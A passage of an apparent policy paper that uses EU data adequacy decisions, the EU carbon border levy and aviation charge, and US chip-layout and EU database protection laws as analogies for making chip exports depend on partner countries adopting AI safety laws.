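The adequacy process had a clear effect on the details of South Korea's data protection law. The country already had a Personal Information Protection Act, but it differed from the GDPR in several ways, so the Korean regulator issued binding "Supplementary Rules", which became part of the EU's adequacy decision of December 2021. The rules clarified how companies could reuse European data, required companies to notify people whose data they had obtained from someone else, and set out when the regulator could order corrections. The South Korean government also gave assurances about police and intelligence access.

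South Korea then amended the act in 2023 and 2025. According to the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2026), the act now contains some of the Supplementary Rules, including limits on sending data on to other countries. Those rules now protect everyone's data, so the regulator no longer needs separate versions for Europeans. The amendments also gave people the right to withdraw consent and to move their data between services. In November 2026 the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, welcomed the Korean authority's stronger enforcement powers.

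The exemption was the main reason for the Supplementary Rules, since Korea wrote them to close gaps with the GDPR. The later amendments are weaker evidence of its influence, because Korea already had its exemption and may have wanted the same reforms for its own citizens.

Japan's regulator also wrote additional rules for European data before the EU's decision of January 2019. The rules gave stronger protection to information about sexual orientation and trade union membership. They covered data that a company planned to delete within six months, which Japan's general law excluded. Japan later removed that exclusion for all data.

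In both countries, companies at first had to protect European data better than their own citizens' data. A country could do the same with AI by requiring safety tests only in data centres that use imported chips. That might be enough while nearly all its advanced chips were imported, but the rule would cover less as domestic or rival chips became available.

The UK had to keep its existing rules rather than adopt new ones. The GDPR was still part of its law when it left the EU, and the Commission's adequacy decisions of June 2021 were due to expire after four years. In June 2025 the Commission extended them while it assessed a new British data law. *EU gives green light to UK's DUAA adequacy* (2025), from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, reports that the Commission drafted a finding in July that protection remained essentially equivalent. The Commission renewed the decisions in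 December.

The British government had good reason to keep the new law close enough to the GDPR to win renewal. If it dropped changes for that reason, the exemption worked as leverage, but a count of new laws would not include them. An expiry date strengthens this incentive because the exemption ends unless the Commission renews it, whereas an ordinary decision continues until someone ends it.

The EU's adequacy decision for Brazil, adopted on 26 January 2026, is harder to credit to the exemption. Brazil had passed its law in 2018, and Kanstinger (2026) reports in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards* that the European board found it closely aligned with the GDPR. Brazil recognised EU law in return. According to Duball in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, the arrangement was also part of a broader trade partnership with Latin American countries. Brazil therefore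 had other reasons to want it.

### The United States and the Court of Justice

The United States is the best test of whether the EU lowers its standard for a partner it can't easily do without. The US had no general privacy law for companies when any of its three arrangements with the EU began. Each arrangement let companies join by promising to follow a set of privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce.

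| Arrangement | In force | Protection against surveillance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | 2000–2015 | Principles gave way to national security needs | Court of Justice annulled it (*Schrems I*) |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Ombudsperson in the State Department | Court of Justice annulled it (*Schrems II*) |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Executive order limiting surveillance, and a Data Protection Review Court | General Court upheld it in 2025; appeal pending |

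Both judgments followed complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, about Facebook's transfers of his data. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarises the Court's findings that American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. In 2015 the Court objected to laws that gave authorities general access to the content of communications and gave Europeans no legal remedy. In 2020 it found that surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

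The Commission had accepted both arrangements, so it was the Court that upheld the standard. Losing the exemption also changed American rules. In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and the administration created the review court to hear Europeans' complaints. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (Propp and Swire, 2026) describes this mechanism as a response to *Schrems II*. Governments seldom accept foreign demands about their intelligence agencies, so these changes are stronger evidence of leverage than a new consumer right in a privacy law.

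But the change is easy to reverse. The review court is part of the executive branch, and a president can alter the order behind it without Congress. Schrems's organisation, noyb, calls the third arrangement largely a copy of the first two (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). The Commission's first review, in 2024, however, found that the US had put all the required elements in place, including an independent redress mechanism (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*).

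Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the new arrangement over the review court's independence and the bulk collection of data without prior authorisation. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October (official notice, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, EUR-Lex, 2025).

A new problem arose on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and by noyb's count the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. A month later, the board's chair urged the Commission to review the arrangement in light of the ruling (Talus (2026), in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). An August article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2026)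 argued that the president's power to dismiss commissioners rules out oversight close to the European standard.

EU and US officials defended the arrangement in November, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and had a duty to do so. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the arrangement, not government access to data, and that the Commission was still assessing it.

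Neither reply fully answers the objection. The GDPR requires a supervisory authority to be independent as well as powerful, and that requirement covers companies' use of data too. The Commission also has strong reasons to be lenient. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the arrangement. Ferracane and colleagues estimate that the other exempt countries gain trade with one another only if the United States is exempt too. If Arden's largest chip customer stopped applying its AI safety law, Arden's trade ministry would have similar reasons to wait.

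### The charge of unequal treatment

Critics say that strong partners get easier terms while poorer countries wait. *Unlocking EU Global Digital Trade* (2023), by the think tank ITIF, raised concerns about bias and politicisation, and said little was known about how the EU chose countries or carried out its assessments. It contrasted this with the UK, which publishes more about its own assessments. An earlier version of Ferracane and colleagues' paper called the exempt countries a "de facto (discriminatory) club".

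No African country has an EU adequacy decision yet. Kenya adopted a law in 2019 that largely mirrors the GDPR, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*. Formal talks with the EU began in May 2024 (Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya and European Union launched first Adequacy Dialogue on the African continent* (2024)), and Kenya's data commissioner hoped for a decision by mid-2025. The two sides finished negotiating only in November 2026 and still have to adopt their decisions, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026).

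The EU has treated the United States more favorably than Kenya in some respects but not all. Replacing Privacy Shield with the third American arrangement took three years, longer than Kenya's talks have lasted so far. The arrangement also covers only companies that join, whereas a full decision covers a country's companies generally. The difference in terms is harder to defend. Kenya has a general privacy law and had to convince the EU that its regulator was independent, whereas the Commission has kept the American decision in force while it considers whether the FTC is still independent enough.

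The Commission generally responds that it applies one legal test to every country. When the Commission renewed the British decisions, its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, called the UK an "important strategic partner" but said the renewal reflected an assessment of British law, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU renews post-Brexit data decision*. In 2017, the Commission published criteria for choosing which countries to assess first: trade ties, the volume of data flows, a country's potential as a model for its region, and the political relationship. The criteria partly answer ITIF's complaint about secrecy, but they openly favour important partners and are broad enough to justify almost any order of assessment.

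For AI, safety would be a reason to assess the countries with the most computing power first. The country granting exemptions could publish the order of assessments and set a deadline for each, so that a smaller country that had already passed its AI safety law would not lose access to chips while it waited.

### Assessing AI laws in the same way

Adequacy assessments are slow compared with AI development. The formal stage for Brazil took less than five months, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Commission implementing decision on the adequate level of protection of personal data* (2026). That excludes the earlier talks, which lasted two and a half years in Kenya's case. The Commission published its first review of South Korea more than four and a half years after the adequacy decision. In that time, AI developers can release several generations of models. An equivalence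 test that listed specific dangerous abilities could be out of date before the first country qualified, so it would be better to test whether a country's regulator can update its own requirements and stop a release.

The work is also expensive, though the Commission's reports give no total cost. The decision on South Korea takes up 90 pages of the EU's official journal. The review of that decision involved a formal meeting, evidence from outside groups, and many exchanges with Korean officials before and after the meeting. If 50 countries joined an AI scheme with four-year reviews, the assessing body would have to complete twelve or thirteen reviews a year and also handle new applications. Its staff would need to understand AI testing as well as foreign law.

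Judging how well a country enforces its law is harder than judging what the law requires. The South Korean review had evidence of enforcement, such as fines on Google and Meta and an investigation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. But the Commission still recommended that the regulator start random checks on compliance with the Supplementary Rules, which were written for the exemption. Without such checks, companies could break these rules unnoticed, and an assessor might take the lack of reported violations as a sign of compliance.

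Schrems could challenge the Commission because his own data had gone to the United States. If Belmark stopped applying its AI safety law, nobody in Arden could show that this had affected them personally until an accident happened, and a court ruling would then come too late to prevent it. An AI scheme would therefore need to let someone who hasn't been personally affected, such as an independent safety institute, challenge an exemption in court.

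## The record of carbon charges on imports and flights

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges for the emissions of imported goods and deducts any carbon price paid abroad. This requires a simpler comparison than an adequacy decision does, because carbon prices are numbers. An earlier EU carbon charge on foreign airlines also offered relief to countries that acted themselves, but the EU suspended most of the charge within a year.

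### How the levy works

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) created the EU's carbon levy on imports. The levy covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). European producers of these goods must hold an allowance, which they can buy on the EU's emissions market, for each tonne of CO2 they emit. Without the levy, some production could move to countries with no such cost, known as carbon leakage.

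Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions of their goods. The certificate price follows the average price at EU allowance auctions, according to the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. Certificates cost €75.36 a tonne in the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 in the second (SteelOrbis, 2026) and €82.32 in the third (Crane, 2026, *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*).

This simplified example leaves out the phase-in. Suppose that making a tonne of steel in Belmark emits 2 tonnes of CO2 and that the EU price is €75 a tonne of CO2. If Belmark has no carbon price, the importer owes 2 × €75 = €150. If the steelmaker has already paid €20 a tonne of CO2 at home, the EU deducts €40 and the importer owes €110. The total is €150 in both cases, but in the second, €40 goes to Belmark's treasury.

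In practice the charge is still much smaller, because European producers receive some allowances free and importers get a matching reduction. The EU is phasing out both between 2026 and 2034. In 2026 the reduction is 97.5% of a benchmark, the emissions of an efficient producer. If the benchmark were 1.8 tonnes, the importer in the example would owe about €18 for 2026, €80 for 2030 and the full €150 for 2034, before any deduction for a carbon price paid in the country of origin.

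Nobody has yet paid even the smaller amount. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026). Every foreign law that the levy has prompted so far was therefore passed in expectation of the charge. Other governments had time to legislate because the EU announced the levy in 2019, proposed a law in 2021 and began with two years of reporting without payment. S. 4214 would give them no such time, because its ban on chip exports would start on enactment.

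The levy also fully exempts goods from Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, because these countries belong to the EU's emissions market or have linked their own to it. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)564*, also required producers there to pay the carbon price, with no rebates beyond those the EU allows. Norway and Iceland will apply the levy to their own imports from January 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*. This resembles the strong version of certification that Trager and colleagues proposed, in which members also restrict trade with outsiders.

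### The contest over who keeps the money

The EU deducts carbon prices already paid abroad from its carbon charge on imports. This gives a foreign finance ministry a reason to want a carbon price, since without one the EU collects the money. Fischer and Mehling (2026) argue in *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* that this has turned some domestic opponents of carbon pricing into supporters.

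Industry has less to gain. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that foreign producers of the covered goods commonly sell only 1% to 6% of their output to the EU. Suppose Belmark makes 100 tonnes of this steel and sells 5 of them there. A home price of €20 raises €200 on those 5 tonnes, money that would otherwise have gone to the EU, and €3,800 on the other 95. Belmark as a whole keeps the money, but its steelmakers pay a new charge on nearly everything they sell.

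Belmark's government could try to avoid this by charging only exports to Europe, or by giving its steelmakers free allowances. The EU's rules of November 2026 deal with both. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that a foreign scheme counts only if it binds producers and covers goods sold at home as well as exports. Importers can deduct only what the producer paid after free allowances, refunds and other compensation. An independent certifier has to check the payment records, unless the importer uses a default price that the Commission publishes for the country.

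The deduction guards against unenforced laws better than anything in the export control or data schemes. Each euro that producers pay for carbon at home takes a euro off the EU's charge, so if a country doesn't enforce its carbon law, its exporters get no deduction. The EU doesn't have to accuse the government of bad faith or withdraw an exemption.

This would be hard to copy in an AI scheme because no unit measures how much safety a law provides. A chip ban also raises no money that Belmark's treasury could recover. A charge on chips could provide such money if Arden reduced it by the fees that Belmark's developers paid for independent safety tests, but the size of a fee is a poor measure of a test's quality.

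Exporters can also lower the charge without any new law. A company with one clean steelworks and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. This doesn't change total emissions. The Commission's impact assessment cited an estimate that such reshuffling could reach 80% for the covered goods, but left the estimate out of its main modelling because it was so uncertain. In the adoption formula, reshuffling raises s, the share of the loss that a country can avoid while refusing the rule.

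### What other countries did

Türkiye is the clearest case. Mehmet Emin Birpınar, then its chief climate negotiator, called the levy "a very big threat" because 48% of Turkish exports went to the EU (quoted in Wolfram and Clausing, 2023). Türkiye is the second-largest exporter of the covered goods to the EU by tonnage (Oral, *AB karbon faturasını artırdı*, 2026). The government's economic programme for 2024–2026 promised an emissions market compatible with the levy. A climate law followed in July 2025, after preparations that began in 2019, the year the EU announced its plan. The law also provides for a Turkish border levy, according to TKSD's *Climate Law Entered into Force with Publication in the Official Gazette* (2025).

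The design of Türkiye's emissions trading market is stronger evidence than the dates. The Directorate of Climate Change's *Draft Regulation on the Emissions Trading System of Türkiye Released* limits the 2026–2027 pilot phase to the sectors that the EU levy covers. But the government also had other motives. CMS's *Türkiye’s New Climate Law* mentions the country's goal of net zero emissions by 2053 and its bid to host the COP31 climate conference.

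The pilot also gives companies free allowances for all their emissions up to a benchmark. A Turkish steelmaker that meets the benchmark pays nothing, so its European customer has nothing to deduct. Türkiye would pass a test that required only a carbon market, although many of its producers don't yet pay a carbon price.

China's carbon market has a weaker link to the levy. China ran regional pilot markets from 2013 and opened a national market for power stations in July 2021, two days after the Commission published its proposal for the levy. In 2025 it added steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the levy covers. The levy may have influenced the timing, but China had planned to extend the market to heavy industry years earlier and had its own target of carbon neutrality by 2060. The EU now recognises the Chinese market, but only the cost of allowances that companies bought can count towards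 a deduction from the levy, according to Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026). Most Chinese allowances are free.

India changed its energy law in December 2022 to allow carbon trading and set up a scheme the following year. Press reports named Europe's carbon levy on imports as one reason, and India's steel exports to Europe gave it a clear reason to respond. But the scheme also grew out of a market in energy-saving certificates that India had run since 2012. The new scheme sets each plant a target for emissions per unit of output, and only plants that miss their target have to buy credits, so the average price per tonne emitted is likely to be low.

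Brazil passed its carbon market law in December 2024. A 2009 climate law had already provided for such a market, and Brazil was preparing to host the COP30 conference, so the levy was at most one of several reasons for the new law. The levy may still have helped supporters finish a long debate. The market will not operate fully until about 2030.

The UK had a carbon price long before the levy, first as an EU member and since 2021 through its own market. The levy made rejoining the European market more valuable. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to work towards linking their markets, which would exempt British goods from the levy. The British government said this would save companies £800 million in payments to the EU. The link was also part of a wider effort to repair relations after Brexit. In November 2026 the EU's rules still listed the UK among the countries whose carbon prices importers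 could deduct.

Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, notes that some of the large emerging economies that criticise the levy most are also building carbon markets, and that most of the planned markets are explicitly linked to the levy. A government can object to a rule while complying with it, so protests alone are poor evidence that leverage has failed.

### What the statistics and models add

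From 2019 to August 2025, the number of carbon pricing schemes in force outside the EU rose from 32 to 57, according to World Bank figures cited by Fischer and Mehling. That total includes schemes, such as China's, that governments had planned before the levy. To isolate the levy's effect, a study has to compare countries that sell a lot of the covered goods to Europe with countries that sell little.

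*Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, did this for 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. It found that more exposed countries had announced significantly more carbon pricing policies since 2019. On average, one percentage point more exposure raised the probability of adopting such a policy by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. Bruegel's summary of the research, *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026), says that poorer countries have barely responded, probably because they lack the money and administrators.

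This is the best statistical evidence so far that a conditional charge changes foreign laws, but it has two limits. First, announcements and new laws meet only the first measure of success, and Türkiye's free allowances show how much the two measures can differ. Second, exposure to the charge is hard to separate from closeness to the EU. Ukraine and the western Balkan countries trade heavily with the EU and also hope to join it, which would require them to adopt its carbon market anyway. A comparison that left out candidate countries would be more convincing.

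*How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a model of how trading partners' responses to the levy could affect emissions. The model covers 43 countries and 56 sectors and sets the EU's carbon price at $100 a tonne. In the model, each trading partner either pays the levy or joins a coalition with its own carbon price, whichever is better for its economy.

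| Scenario | Cut in global emissions per year |
|---|---|
| EU carbon price, no levy | 305 million tonnes |
| EU carbon price with the levy | 399 million tonnes |
| The same, with other countries free to respond | 691 million tonnes |

The foreign response adds about three times the levy's direct effect. In the model, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan join. Extending the levy to more sectors could bring in others, including the United States, but China would join only at a carbon price below $20.

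The four countries that join do not include Türkiye, India or Brazil, where most of the debate about the levy's influence has taken place. One likely reason is that the real deduction applies to any carbon price actually paid, however low, so a country can respond to the levy without matching the EU. This may also explain why the record looks better than Nordhaus's work would suggest. He found that a charge on the carbon in imports would do little to recruit members to a climate club, but his club had a minimum price.

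Other studies also find that the direct effect is small. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reports an estimate of a 0.2% cut in emissions. Fischer and Mehling note that the covered imports account for at most 0.6% of global emissions, whereas new or wider carbon markets in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam could cover another 12.5%. However, a carbon market does little to cut the emissions it covers if its price is near zero.

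The financial leverage also looks modest. Dolphin and Ferrucci (2026), in *The EU's CBAM*, put the cost at no more than 1.2% of any partner's exports to the EU, though it could be sizeable for steel and aluminium. Several governments changed their laws anyway, which suggests that C, the cost of adopting the rule, was also low. A carbon market with mostly free allowances is cheap to create. An AI safety law that delayed the release of a country's best models could cost much more, in which case a small threat would not be enough.

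On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend the carbon border charge to 417 more products made largely of steel and aluminium from 2028. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) reports that the annual value of covered imports would grow from €111 billion to €265 billion. The European Parliament and the member states still have to adopt the deal formally.

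### Fairness, cost and relief

In September 2023, African leaders said that countries should agree on environmental tariffs together. India, China, Brazil and South Africa asked that year's UN climate conference to discuss "unilateral and coercive" trade measures, including the EU's carbon border levy. Russia took its complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) says that the dispute resurfaced at COP30 in Brazil, and that many see the levy as unfair to developing countries and a limit on how they can industrialise.

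The Paris Agreement of 2015 gives these governments a strong argument, because it lets each country choose its own climate policies and expects more from rich countries. A country that cuts emissions by regulating factories or subsidising clean power gets no deduction, because the EU recognises only explicit carbon prices. Its steelmakers may spend as much on cutting emissions as Belmark's pay in carbon tax and still face the full charge on whatever they emit. The levy can also move money from poorer countries to the EU budget, although rich countries have promised climate finance to poorer ones.

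The EU replies that importers pay the same carbon price as European producers, and that the levy is meant to prevent carbon leakage, not to protect industry. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) also describes the levy as a way to promote decarbonisation worldwide. The equal-price argument is fair as far as competition inside Europe goes, but it doesn't address the complaint that a factory in Mozambique pays far more than one in Germany to borrow for cleaner equipment.

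The evidence on cost is mixed. In *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms*, Clausing, Colmer and colleagues examined individual aluminium and steel plants and found that those in poorer countries do not systematically emit more per tonne of metal. They conclude that such levies largely avoid burdening poorer countries disproportionately. But if those countries are the least able to set up a carbon market, as Bruegel found, more of what their exporters pay will go to the EU.

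Fischer and Mehling would make an exception for the 44 least developed countries, which have about 14% of the world's population and produced about 1.1% of its CO2 from fuel and industry in 2019. For example, the EU could treat a payment of €20 a tonne as full compliance when its own price is €80, and let exporters make that payment by buying carbon credits. This would weaken the levy very little, because these countries export so few of the covered goods. An AI scheme could make a similar exception for countries with no large data centres, so that they don't have to hire inspectors they don't need.

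The United States obtained a concession without having a national carbon price or offering to adopt one. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the Commission noted American concerns about smaller companies and promised to work on "additional flexibilities" in how it applied the levy. The United States was negotiating over much larger tariffs at the time. The statement did not exempt American goods, but the Indian government later said that its own trade agreement with the EU, concluded in January 2026, entitled it to any flexibility the EU gave to another country. If the EU honours that, any flexibility it gives the United States will also reduce the levy's pressure on India.

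European buyers have also pressed for relief. *Trade Measures & Tariffs*, by the business group WBCSD, describes a debate over exempting fertilisers, which farmers want to keep cheap. The December deal sets out a process for temporary exemptions when "serious and unforeseen circumstances" would harm the EU's own market. These exemptions don't depend on the exporting country's rules, so each one would give foreign governments a reason to lobby or wait instead of legislating. Arden could create the same problem if a shortage of chips or a campaign by cloud companies persuaded it to suspend its ban.

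### The charge on foreign airlines

The EU had tried something similar with flights. A 2008 directive added aviation to its emissions market from January 2012. Every airline, European or foreign, had to hold allowances for the emissions from each flight into or out of the EU, including the part over oceans and other countries.

The directive also contained a conditional exemption, under which the EU could stop charging for flights to Europe from a country that took its own measures to reduce their climate impact. The preamble referred to measures with an environmental effect "at least equivalent" to the EU's, but the directive gave no method for measuring this and no reduced charge for measures that fell short. Flights from Europe to that country would stay in the EU scheme.

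No major country took up the offer. China, India, Russia, the United States and others formed a coalition against the charge. In Moscow in February 2012, more than 20 governments signed a declaration listing possible countermeasures, which included barring their airlines from taking part, reopening agreements on air routes and imposing new charges on European airlines. China had already told its airlines not to join without permission. In March, Airbus said China was holding up about $12 billion in orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying.

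The sums involved were small, because the EU gave away about 85% of the allowances and the rest were cheap that year. The coalition objected mainly to the principle that the EU could charge for emissions in other countries' airspace. European airlines and Airbus, fearing retaliation, pressed their governments to back down. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the charge in December 2011, but under this political pressure the Commission proposed in November 2012 to suspend it on flights to and from other continents and keep it for flights within Europe.

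The official reason was to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) time to agree on a global measure. In 2016 its members adopted CORSIA, under which airlines buy carbon credits to offset only the emissions above a baseline, now 85% of the 2019 level. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026 and becomes compulsory for most large aviation countries in 2027. China, India, Russia and Brazil did not volunteer.

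The threat probably had some effect, because ICAO had discussed aviation emissions since the 1990s without agreeing on a global scheme. But the resulting scheme, CORSIA, was much weaker than the rule the EU had tried to spread. In 2023 the EU extended the suspension to the end of 2026 and told the Commission to assess CORSIA by July 2026. If the scheme proved too weak, the Commission was to propose charging for flights leaving Europe from 2027.

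### Why the import levy has lasted longer

The most important difference between the two charges may be who has to pay. The flight charge applied to foreign airlines, whose governments could order them not to comply. The EU would then have had to fine Air China or ground its aircraft, and risk China doing the same to Lufthansa. The import levy applies to the European importer. China can object to it, but cannot stop a German company from buying certificates in Germany.

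The import levy also had more support from European industry. Airbus and the airlines had a great deal to lose from the flight charge, whereas many European steelmakers want protection from cheaper imports as they lose their free allowances. The levy's slow phase-in also helped, as did the spread of carbon pricing since 2012, which made a deduction for carbon prices paid abroad useful to more countries. Two cases are too few to tell how much each factor mattered. The levy's hardest years are still to come, since importers will start paying in 2027 and the charge will grow until 2034.

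A ban on chip exports resembles the levy on imports in that it binds companies within reach of the country that imposes it. Belmark cannot order an American chipmaker to break American law. Duties placed directly on Belmark's AI developers would be more like the charge on flights, because Belmark could tell the developers not to comply. The ban is weaker than the levy in that Arden's chipmakers would probably lobby against it, as Airbus did against the charge on flights.

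## Older cases: chip designs, databases and ozone

The carbon levy's record is incomplete, but three older schemes have run long enough to judge. In 1984 the United States made its protection of foreign chip designs depend on matching laws abroad, and in 1996 the EU did the same for databases. From 1990 the members of the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries outside it. Most countries that designed chips adopted the chip rule, the EU's main target never adopted the database rule, and every country in the world joined the ozone treaty.

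### Chip designs

In the early 1980s a chip could take years to design, and a rival could copy it by photographing its layers. Few layouts were inventive enough for a patent, and copyright did not generally cover useful objects. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which became law on 8 November 1984, therefore created a new right protecting layouts for ten years. Rivals could still take a chip apart to study it and use what they learned in their own designs.

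The act's drafters wanted other countries to copy it. Senator Patrick Leahy said they had written it to become "the worldwide standard", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987). Foreign designers could get permanent protection if their country had a suitable treaty with the United States, or if the president found that it protected American designs. The president could make that finding if the country treated Americans like its own citizens or gave them substantially the same protection as American law did.

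Since almost no country had such a law in 1984, Congress added temporary orders in section 914. The Commerce Department could protect a country's designers for a limited time if three conditions held:

- the country was making "good faith efforts and reasonable progress" towards a treaty or a law;
- its citizens and companies were not copying chips;
- the order would promote the act's purposes and good relations between countries.

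A government had to supply evidence of progress, such as draft bills or the reports of official commissions. The Patent and Trademark Office published each request, invited comments and usually held a hearing, so American companies could object to a foreign bill before its parliament voted on it. The first orders lasted only a short time. Japan's expired in June 1986, and the office extended it only to September, with a hearing in July to examine the laws that Japan and others had passed or drafted.

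By February 1987, 16 countries had temporary orders: Japan, Sweden, Canada, Australia and the 12 members of the European Community. Countries passed matching laws over several years. Japan passed its law in May 1985 and began applying it in January 1986. The European Community adopted a directive in December 1986 that required its members to legislate by November 1987, and all but Greece had done so by about 1990. Sweden had a law by early 1987, Australia passed one in 1989, Canada in 1990 and Switzerland in 1992. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, called this a noticeable case of "rapid internationalization" of a national standard.

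### Whether the condition caused the laws

The best evidence that it did is a July 1984 letter to Congress from Akio Morita, chairman of Sony and president of Japan's electronics industry association. Morita asked for an interim period in which foreign designers could register their chips, and promised that the association would ask the Japanese government for a matching law. Japan passed one within a year. The European deadline also fell in the month when the Commerce Department's power to issue temporary orders was due to expire, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

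But Japan's chipmakers had their own reasons to want the law. Curtin (1992), in *The Basics of ASICs*, reports that several commentators attributed the law to strong American urging, while an employee of Toshiba's American subsidiary pointed to the growing threat of copying by companies in Taiwan and Malaysia. The American chip industry had good reason to praise section 914, but its representatives told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it would be wrong to attribute the foreign laws to the condition. They thought other governments had acted in their own interest and that the condition had made them act sooner.

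Registration figures support that view. Of the 1,263 designs the US Copyright Office registered in 1985, 481 were Japanese, 39 were British and only 26 came from other foreign countries. Japan had by far the most to lose and legislated first. India and Brazil, which had few designs to protect and hoped to build up chip industries, gave American negotiators the most trouble over a treaty.

The leverage was also incomplete, because a foreign company could get American protection without an order by selling its chip first in the United States. The Copyright Office tried to close another route, in which a foreign designer transferred only the American rights to an American company, but backed down after critical comments. The head of the office still worried that this route would make foreign governments less interested in the orders.

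### What the chip law achieved

The United States could check Japan's compliance fairly easily. American chipmakers feared that Japanese officials would use registration to shut them out, and in June 1986 one company complained of problems with its applications. American officials raised the matter with Japan, which resolved it quickly. By February 1987 Japan had approved all 871 applications it had ruled on, 100 of them from foreign companies.

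Japan still did not receive permanent protection. The American industry opposed granting it to individual countries because it wanted to keep its bargaining power for a treaty. *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study* (Goldberg 1993) found that 19 countries had received temporary orders and none had received a presidential proclamation. Congress had twice extended the power to issue orders, the second time until July 1995. Temporary orders would suit AI, because a country could keep buying chips while its parliament debated a safety law. But if a country that had fully complied still had only temporary orders years later, others would doubt that compliance could ever earn them secure access.

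Goldberg called the method "arm-twisting" and suspected that resentment of it had hindered cooperation on a treaty. Japan is a partial counterexample, because its own industry had asked for the temporary orders. The complaint fits the treaty talks better. The United States, Japan and the European Community rejected terms in a 1989 treaty on chip layouts, and by May 1990 only eight countries had signed it, including India and China. Most other countries accepted the rule through the 1994 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization, of which chip layouts were a small part.

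The law may not have done much for chip designers. Kasch (1993) counted one published court case in its first eight years. That could mean the law deterred copying, but Goldberg reports a common view in the industry that the exception for studying rivals' chips was so broad that the law offered little protection. He also warns that the definition of a chip was too narrow for newer designs, such as transistors grown on an insulator. Countries that had matched the American text would have copied that weakness. An AI law that defines dangerous models by a fixed amount of computing power could go out of date in the same way.

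### Databases

In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that effort alone did not qualify for copyright, so a company that had gathered the names and numbers in a telephone directory could not use copyright to stop a rival from copying them. By contrast, the EU's Database Directive of March 1996 gave anyone who made a substantial investment in a database a 15-year right to stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of its contents.

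Companies from outside the EU had this right only if their home country offered comparable protection. The United States was the obvious target because it had the world's largest database industry. The condition prompted a member of Congress to introduce a matching bill within weeks, but such bills failed in four Congresses, as Trosow records.

| Congress | Bill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | A new property right lasting 25 years | No vote |
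| 1997–98 | A ban on taking a substantial part of a database and harming its market | The House passed it, but the Senate did not |
| 1999–2000 | Two rivals: a broad ban like the previous one, and a narrower ban on selling a copied database in competition with the original | Neither reached a vote of the full House |
| 2003–04 | A ban on copying that harmed a database's market | One House committee backed it and another opposed it |

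Large publishers pressed for the new right. The EU's condition was one of the main arguments for a bill, according to *Intellectual Property Protection for Noncreative Databases* (Schrader and Jeweler, 1999), a report for Congress. Scientists, universities and libraries opposed it, as did some internet and financial data companies. A climate researcher may combine measurements from dozens of collections, and under a broad right each owner could have charged for its part or refused permission. *History of Database Protection* (Linn, 2000), written at the US National Research Council, examined how the bills could harm science. Opponents also doubted that Congress could protect facts in this way after the Supreme Court's ruling.

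These groups were well organised, and the EU's condition gave them little reason to compromise. An American publisher that wanted the European right could produce its databases through a company established in an EU country, so the firms with the most at stake could avoid the restriction and had less reason to fight for a law at home. In the adoption formula, s was high, B was doubtful and C included a long fight with scientists and libraries. The EU offered no temporary protection to a country that was making progress. A 1996 attempt to write the database right into a world treaty also failed.

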